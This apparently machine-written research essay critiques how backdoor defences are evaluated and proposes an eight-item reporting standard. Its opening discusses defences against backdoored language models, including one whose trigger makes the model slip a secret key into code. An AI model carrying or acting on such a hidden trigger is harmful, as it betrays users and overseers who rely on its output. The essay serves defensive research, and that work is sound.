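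Some defences assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a second backdoor with the same aim and a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. This also weakens the unknown backdoor. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success rates for three kinds of trigger fell from 84%, 93% and 78% to 1%, 7% and 2%. Fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests, which relies on the same knowledge, lowered the rates to 58%, 88% and 24%.

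Knowing the unknown backdoor's aim matters because a dummy backdoor with a different aim did not reliably remove it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also reports that removing one backdoor can weaken others, so defenders may eventually need to know less about the attack.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, measure how much knowing the trigger helps. Their method, NEEDLE, assumes the defender has already identified the trigger. NEEDLE compares the model's internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger, then edits the weights to remove the difference while preserving the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

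Two of the baselines train on the same 100 clean examples. Ordinary fine-tuning uses them unchanged, and overwrite fine-tuning inserts the trigger into each prompt but keeps the normal response. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks.

| Method | Knows the trigger | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
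| Overwrite fine-tuning | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

On Gemma, NEEDLE leads ordinary fine-tuning by 67.6 points. Knowing the trigger accounts for 39.8 of those points, and the other 27.8 are NEEDLE's lead over a baseline that also knows the trigger. Kim and colleagues report this lead separately for each attack, so readers can check where it comes from.

NEEDLE's advantage over overwrite fine-tuning comes entirely from the two attacks that make the model insert a secret key into code. On these, the attack success rate was 84% to 92% with overwrite fine-tuning and 0% with NEEDLE. On the other four attacks, the rate was at most 1% with overwrite fine-tuning, while with NEEDLE it reached 6.5% on Gemma and 15.5% on Qwen.

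The coding backdoor activates only when a prompt contains the trigger and also asks for code. Overwrite fine-tuning used the same general-purpose examples for every attack, so few of its prompts are likely to have activated this backdoor. For these two attacks, NEEDLE used coding prompts chosen to suit the backdoor. Both methods had access to the trigger, so this difference in prompts may explain NEEDLE's whole lead over overwrite fine-tuning.

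## What surveys and benchmarks record, and what a comparable report contains

Researchers handle baselines that need disallowed data in several ways, but published comparisons don't show how common each one is. The largest survey of backdoor defences, *SoK*, collected much of the information needed to find out. Abad, Krček and colleagues read 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. They entered the details of each paper in a spreadsheet, including its baselines and whether its defence needs labelled or unlabelled data beyond the training set.

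The survey's fields do not include the data that each paper gave its baselines, so the share of papers with privileged baselines is still unknown. Someone could use the spreadsheet to narrow the search by picking out the defences that need no labelled data, finding those whose papers compare them with fine-tuning, NAD or another method that needs it, and reading only those papers.

### What 183 papers report

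Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, which is what the user with the street photographs has. Another 33% control the training. Abad and colleagues found that many defences need auxiliary models, which the defender often has to train from scratch. Among defences that screen data before training, poisoned samples are the second most common resource, although a defender would rarely have examples of every possible attack. Many methods also assume access to clean training data. They call this assumption unrealistic for models shared through large public repositories, where users never see the training set.

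They therefore call for defences that depend on neither auxiliary models nor training data, clean or poisoned. But they suggest replacing clean training data with other samples from the same distribution, without saying that those samples should be unlabelled. The survey supports the complaint that users cannot get the original training images, but it does not show that users cannot get a few hundred labelled images of their own.

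Papers usually compare a new defence with five or six older ones, but at least four papers compare it with none. Fine-Pruning is the third most popular baseline. Its full version needs labelled images, so a researcher who tests a label-free defence against the usual baselines will probably have to decide how to handle that requirement. The most popular baselines are also old, and the newest of them, ABL, is from 2021.

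Many papers omit one of the two basic scores, attack success rate and clean accuracy. Papers report an attack success rate for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%, respectively. Some of the defences missing a score are detectors, for which other scores make more sense, but a defence that changes the model needs both.

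Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences. They assumed every defender has a clean hold-out set, and followed no single threat model because each defence has its own assumptions. Their results therefore show how a defence performs with roughly the resources its designers intended, but do not rank defences under one access setting.

In the ImageNet experiments, META-SIFT kept the attack success rate at 1% or below with 66% to 80% clean accuracy, while NAD and I-BAU severely damaged the models. META-SIFT starts with the whole suspect training set, whereas the other two repair a finished model with a small clean sample. All three ran with the default settings in their released code, which may suit smaller datasets. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of META-SIFT's method from the effects of its larger dataset and its settings.

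### BackdoorBench and the 5% sample

A benchmark can make comparisons more equal by fixing what each method receives, as BackdoorBench does for clean data. Its first version, from 2022, had eight attacks and nine defences, and the July 2024 version has 20 attacks and 32 defences. In the newer version, Wu and colleagues give fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse a clean sample equal to 5% of the training set, so a difference between two of these defences can't come from one having more clean images.

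A fixed share of the training set gives a different number of clean images per class on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, 5% is 250 images per class, compared with 25 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and an average of about 46 on the German road signs. If a defence does worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, the cause may be the larger number of classes or having a tenth as many clean examples of each.

The clean sample also comes from the training set, so the model has usually learned those images already. In tests with the label-consistent attack, when 5% of the data was poisoned, the backdoored model correctly classified 99% of its fine-tuning images before the defence began. At 10% poisoning it classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model that already fits the clean sample changes little when it trains on that sample again. If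 so, 2,500 new photographs might help a defender more than 2,500 training images, and the benchmark would understate how well fine-tuning works with new photographs.

BackdoorBench sorts a defence's inputs into three categories: a backdoored model, a clean subset and a poisoned dataset. It has no category for unlabelled images, so it would classify Pang and colleagues' method the same way as fine-tuning. The categories also leave out pre-trained models and the data used for tuning, such as the attack success rates that BackdoorBench uses to set ANP's pruning threshold.

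One of the benchmark's combined scores does remove a side benefit of labels. The defence effectiveness rate is

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{acc}})+1}{2},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy. A gain in clean accuracy counts for nothing, so a baseline gets no credit for using its labelled images as extra training data. But the score can hide a ruined model. In the road-sign example with 93% clean accuracy and 98% ASR, doing nothing scores 0.50, the successful defence scores 0.965, and the model that answers "stop" to everything scores 0.575. A paper that reports DER should still print both of the scores it combines.

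### RobustBench and the extra-data flag

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under adversarial perturbations and lets researchers train them on any data. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that the leaderboard highlights the use of extra training data because it gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. Readers can then compare models that use extra data separately from those that don't. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, reports that 26.5% of the robust CIFAR-10 models and 23.7% of the CIFAR-100 models use extra data. It calculates its reference scores both with and without entries that use extra data.

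The maintainers run the standard attack on each submitted model, so every model faces the same test and some scores differ from the published ones. The model that Carmon and colleagues trained with 500,000 extra images scored 62.5% in their paper but 59.5% on the leaderboard. TRADES, their baseline without extra images, drops from 55.4% to 53.1%, so their model still leads by 6.4 points.

The data flag gets less scrutiny than the score. In the submission instructions, it is a true-or-false field that someone fills in by hand. It does not record how much data the model used, whether the data had labels or how the researchers chose their settings. The model tables in the same instructions omit the flag and rank all the models together.

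Generated images make the flag harder to interpret. Researchers can train an image generator on CIFAR-10 and add its output to the training data. RobustBench marks such entries as using no extra data and mentions the generated images in a note. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) accordingly describes the category as having no extra real-world data. The table shows four CIFAR-10 results for one network design, WideResNet-70-16. The first two come from the list in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), the third is for that paper's own model, and the last comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023).

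| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10 and other real images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images, 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images, 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The training methods also differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of the images. Still, the models trained with generated images score higher under attack than the one trained with real extra images. The 2023 model used 1,000 generated images for every original one, yet a reader who filters out extra data will find it next to models trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

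The rule is defensible if the flag is meant to mark information from outside the dataset, because a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 adds none. However, the rule does not equalise computing time. Pan, Tang and colleagues, in *Rethinking RobustBench*, also ask whether the generated images resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores of models trained on them.

RobustBench differs in how it treats networks trained on other datasets. In a note on its leaderboard for blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, it describes one entry as using extra data indirectly, through two networks trained partly on other datasets. By the same reasoning, AdaptGuard's ImageNet network and the CLIP model in CGD would count as extra data.

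### DomainRobust and its labelled validation images

DomainRobust, the set of tests that Wang and colleagues released with DART, is the closest of the three benchmarks to the street-photograph problem. Its methods train on labelled source images and unlabelled target images. It covers 46 pairs of source and target domains and eleven variants of seven algorithms. All methods start from the same pre-trained model and use the same image alterations during training. The team tried 20 random settings for each method, or ten on VisDA, and repeated everything three times, training 29,700 models.

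These rules remove many of the differences that spoil comparisons between papers. But the benchmark uses labelled images from 20% of each target domain, or 10% on VisDA, to choose settings and stopping points. On OfficeHome that is roughly 480 to 880 images, about as many as Wu and Wang gave ANP in their main tests. Wang and colleagues call this use of target labels an oracle setting and say it gives an upper bound for a user who has no labels.

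DART also uses the labelled images during training to check its current model's accuracy regularly. If accuracy has improved, it uses that model to produce new pseudo-labels. The main pseudo-label baselines get their pseudo-labels once, from a model trained beforehand. The table shows how the source of the pseudo-labels affects DART's accuracy under AutoAttack.

| DART's pseudo-labels | House numbers to handwritten digits | Synthetic digits to digits on photographs | Photographs to sketches |
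|---|---|---|---|
| Produced once, before training | 85.1% | 55.5% | 75.4% |
| From the current model, with no check | 95.9% | 63.4% | 67.9% |
| Replaced when the labelled check improves | 98.2% | 66.5% | 79.5% |

The labelled check added between 2 and 12 points compared with relabelling without a check. Only the largest gain, on sketches, is well beyond the variation between runs. Two other baselines appear to renew their pseudo-labels in the same way as DART, and DART leads the better of them by 1.6 to 3.4 points on these tasks. These two are the fairer baselines because they seem to use the labelled images for the same purposes as DART. None of the results measures what a user without labels would get.

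### What earlier checklists cover

Most parts of a standard for data access have a precedent in earlier guidelines for security experiments. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends stating a precise threat model, testing attacks designed for the particular defence, reporting clean accuracy and releasing code. Its threat model mainly covers what the attacker wants, knows and can do, so a paper could follow the whole checklist without listing the data each baseline received.

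*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) describes ten common mistakes and finds at least three of them in each of 30 papers from leading security conferences. Data snooping, which includes training a model with data that would not be available in practice, corresponds closely to disallowed data. Biased parameter selection, in which settings depend indirectly on the test set, corresponds closely to oracle tuning. But the warnings are mainly about a researcher's own system, where such a mistake makes the new method look better, whereas giving a baseline disallowed data usually makes the new method look worse.

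The guidelines in *SoK* recommend comparing defences that have similar threat models or objectives, and tuning all defences with equal effort if any is tuned. They also recommend repeating runs and reporting execution times and results on models without a backdoor. They do not cover what to do when a well-known baseline has a different threat model, which is the usual problem for a defence that needs no labels.

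### A reporting standard

The following eight items would fill that gap.

1. An access table has one row per method. It lists the training data, the true labels, the data used for tuning, any pre-trained models and what the method knows or assumes about the attack. A method described as label-free may still depend on labels through its tuning or a pre-trained network.
2. The main results table compares methods at equal access. Every method in it uses only what the paper's access setting allows, so the table answers the intended user's question without any guess about the worth of labels. It includes the undefended model and, where the defender can edit the weights, a data-free method such as CLP.
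3. Privileged baselines appear in a separate block, which names their extra data. They show what the user could gain by paying for labels. The best score in the main table should not lose its highlighting because a method in the other block beats it.
4. The paper names the substitute for any missing labels and reports how accurate it is. The choice can decide how strong the baseline is, as it did for adversarial training on VisDA.
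5. A budget curve shows the main methods with several amounts of clean data, including none where they can run without it. The paper gives the number of images per class as well as the share of the training set, and keeps the number of training steps fixed so that readers can separate the effect of data from that of longer training.
6. A contamination test puts a few poisoned samples into each supposedly clean set, including unlabelled ones. Results with perfectly clean data may favour the more fragile defence, as they did with I-BAU.
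7. All methods follow one tuning rule, with the same information and the same number of settings to try. The rule uses only data that the access setting allows, and any oracle-tuned scores appear separately as ceilings. Each result comes from several runs, because ASR varied widely between repeated runs for more than half of the defences that Abad and colleagues tested this way.
8. Each baseline first runs in its original setting, where it should come close to its published score. If it doesn't, the researcher has probably made a mistake in the code or settings.

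The first invented example from the gap identity would look like this in the new format, with an undefended model added:

| Method | Images | True labels | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal access** | | | |
| No defence | None | None | 20% |
| Older method with pseudo-labels | 2,000 | None | 48% |
| New method | 2,000 | None | 62% |
| **Reference: extra data** | | | |
| Older method with true labels | 2,000 | 2,000 | 60% |

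A conventional table would have only the last two rows. This table also shows the lead at equal access, and someone who already uses the older method can see how much 2,000 labels would improve that method.

### The access table for two published papers

The table below applies the first item to AdaptGuard, its main baselines in the SHOT experiments, and the CIFAR-10 comparison by Pang and colleagues. Every method also has the suspect model. The six baselines of Pang and colleagues share a row because they received the same data.

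| Method | Images | True labels | Tuning data | Other trained models | Main assumption about the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT alone | Unlabelled target images | None | Authors to state | None | No defence against backdoors |
| SHOT with adversarial training | Unlabelled target images | None | Authors to state | None | Target images have no trigger |
| ANP, then SHOT | Half of the clean source data, then unlabelled target images | On all source images used | Authors to state | None | Backdoor neurons are sensitive to changes in weights |
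| AdaptGuard, then SHOT | Unlabelled target images | None | Authors to state | ImageNet network | Target images have no trigger |
| Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, MCR, ANP, NAD and I-BAU | 2,500 CIFAR-10 images | On all 2,500 | Authors to state | None | Varies by method |
| Pang and colleagues | 2,500 CIFAR-10 images | None | Not stated for the share of random weights | None | Images have no trigger |

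For AdaptGuard, the table moves ANP out of the main comparison because ANP needs labelled source data. The main competitor is then SHOT with adversarial training, which AdaptGuard beats on OfficeHome by far less than it beats ANP.

Even that comparison is not quite equal, because only AdaptGuard starts from a trusted ImageNet network. The missing baseline would train the same network to copy the suspect model's predictions and then run SHOT with adversarial training. The published tests of AdaptGuard without its adversarial examples come closest to this baseline.

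The rows for Pang and colleagues differ mainly in the labels column. Once the labelled baselines move to the reference block, the main block contains only the undefended model and the new method. NAD and ANP using the suspect model's pseudo-labels would have been natural additions, as would CLP, although Zheng and colleagues published it in the same year.

Outsiders can fill in most of the table from the published descriptions, but they need a statement from the researchers for the tuning column. Readers cannot tell from a setting, such as AdaptGuard's mixture of 60% old and 40% new predictions, what data the researchers used to choose it. A reviewer could ask for this column, and filling it in would take the researchers almost no work.

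### What the extra experiments would cost

Running all eight items takes more computing time than producing one results table. As a rough guide, the 2,798 successful runs in *SoK* took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each.

Suppose a paper compares a new defence with five baselines against six attacks and repeats each test three times. The main table then needs 108 runs. The other experiments might look like this:

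| Experiment | Design | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged baselines | 5 methods, 6 attacks, 3 repeats | 90 |
| Budget curve | 6 methods, 3 more budgets, 2 attacks, 3 repeats | 108 |
| Contamination test | 6 methods, 1 level, 2 attacks, 3 repeats | 36 |
| Reproduction check | 5 baselines, 1 attack, 3 repeats | 15 |

These 249 runs would take about 15 days on one processor at the survey's average time per run. Trying 20 settings per method against one practice attack would add 120 runs, or about a week. Many laboratories can do this on CIFAR-10, where runs are probably shorter than the average. It would be much harder on ImageNet, where some of the survey's runs exceeded limits of 10 or 24 hours or ran out of memory. Researchers also have to repeat failed runs, which adds computing time that a count of successful runs leaves out.

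Researchers can reduce the work by downloading backdoored models from BackdoorBench instead of training their own, and by limiting the budget curve and contamination test to the new method and its two closest competitors. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of verified baseline results, which would save even more work. Each entry would need to include its access setting and tuning rule, or the list would repeat the same problem on a larger scale.

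The access table, the separate blocks and the named substitute require almost no computing. A small laboratory that can do nothing else should do these three, because they prevent the most serious misreading, which is mistaking a privileged baseline for an ordinary one.

### When the substitute cripples the baseline

An equal-access table can be unfair to older methods, which were designed around true labels and can become useless with a poor substitute. For example, nearly any new defence will beat plain fine-tuning on pseudo-labels, so a researcher could follow the standard exactly and still publish a table that overstates the new defence's advantage.

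The separate block makes a weak substitute less misleading by showing how the same baseline performs with real labels. If the baseline scores 60% with labels and 21% without, and the undefended model scores 20%, readers can see that the substitute barely works. They should then treat the older method as having no useful label-free version, rather than as losing to the new defence by a wide margin.

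Researchers can also try several substitutes for each baseline and report the best score. Choosing by test score would be oracle tuning, but here it favours the baselines, so it can only make the new method's lead look smaller, and a win is more convincing. This is practical for methods such as adversarial training, which has several known label-free versions. If a method has none, the main table should leave its row blank and the reference block should report the original version's score.

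Judgement is still needed, because a researcher can deliberately pick three bad substitutes and report the best of them, or implement a good substitute badly by mistake, as Lo and Patel may have done with pseudo-labels. Reporting the accuracy of the pseudo-labels and releasing the code would help others find such mistakes, though probably only after publication.

### Whether a few clean samples are always obtainable

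Some researchers would reject the label-free setting. Xiang and colleagues expect a defender to find some labelled examples, and Abad and colleagues describe a clean hold-out set as a standard assumption. Even DomainRobust, a benchmark for unlabelled targets, uses hundreds of labelled target images. If nearly every real defender can get a few hundred labels, privileged baselines are realistic competitors, and an equal-access table in which no method uses labels applies to very few real defenders.

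This objection is strong for road signs, which most people can label. The user with the street photographs could probably label 500 in a day or two, and should if that gives a much safer model. The objection is weaker for medical scans that need a specialist, for an auditor who must check thousands of models, or for a company that may not let people look at its customers' images. Labelling also does not guarantee clean data, since people in the META-SIFT tests missed many poisoned images.

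Nobody seems to have measured how many real defenders are in each position, so a standard should not depend on the answer. Readers can find their own position on a budget curve. If a labelled method needs only 50 images to overtake the new label-free defence, the new defence is useful to very few people. If the labelled method needs 5,000, many users will prefer the new defence. A conventional table shows only the one point on this curve that the researcher chose.

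The objection also applies to the new method. A defender who has 500 labels can use them to tune or extend a label-free defence, so a fair comparison gives both methods those labels. Papers that say clean samples are easy to get should therefore include the labelled setting in their main table and let every method use the labels.

### Whether defences already face harsher standards than attacks

Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field already makes defence research too difficult. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work across many models, datasets and attackers without reducing accuracy or speed much. Adding eight requirements could discourage researchers from working on defences, which would leave users with more known weaknesses and fewer protections.

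Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 systematic reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 other surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1. The gap was widest at security conferences, which published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three large AI conferences, published slightly more defence papers than attack papers.

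These counts are evidence of an imbalance, but they don't establish its cause. Each review cites a selection of papers, and several reviews cover a particular type of attack. The argument about unequal standards rests mainly on examples from those reviews. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, only about 58% of backdoor defences were tested against an attacker who knew the defence, and fewer than half were reported with clean accuracy. This suggests that many backdoor defences don't meet the harsh standard in practice, and that reviewers may hold some defences to a much stricter standard than others.

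The proposed standard would also relax one demand on defences. At present, a reviewer may reject a label-free method because it loses to ANP with 2,500 labels. If ANP is in a separate block, the researcher can make a smaller claim that the table supports, such as the lowest ASR without labels against six named attacks. Zhang observes that readers tend to take claims about defences as universal, and with an access table they can see which users a claim is about.

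The concern about workload is still reasonable, particularly for small groups. Conferences could require the access table and separate blocks from everyone, and ask for the more demanding experiments only when a paper claims to outperform older methods in general. They could also ask attack papers for a matching table of what the attacker controls and knows, including the share of training data, the labels, the training process and any knowledge of the defence. This would make it easier to recognise attacks that work only under generous assumptions about the attacker, and the extra reporting would not fall only on defence papers.
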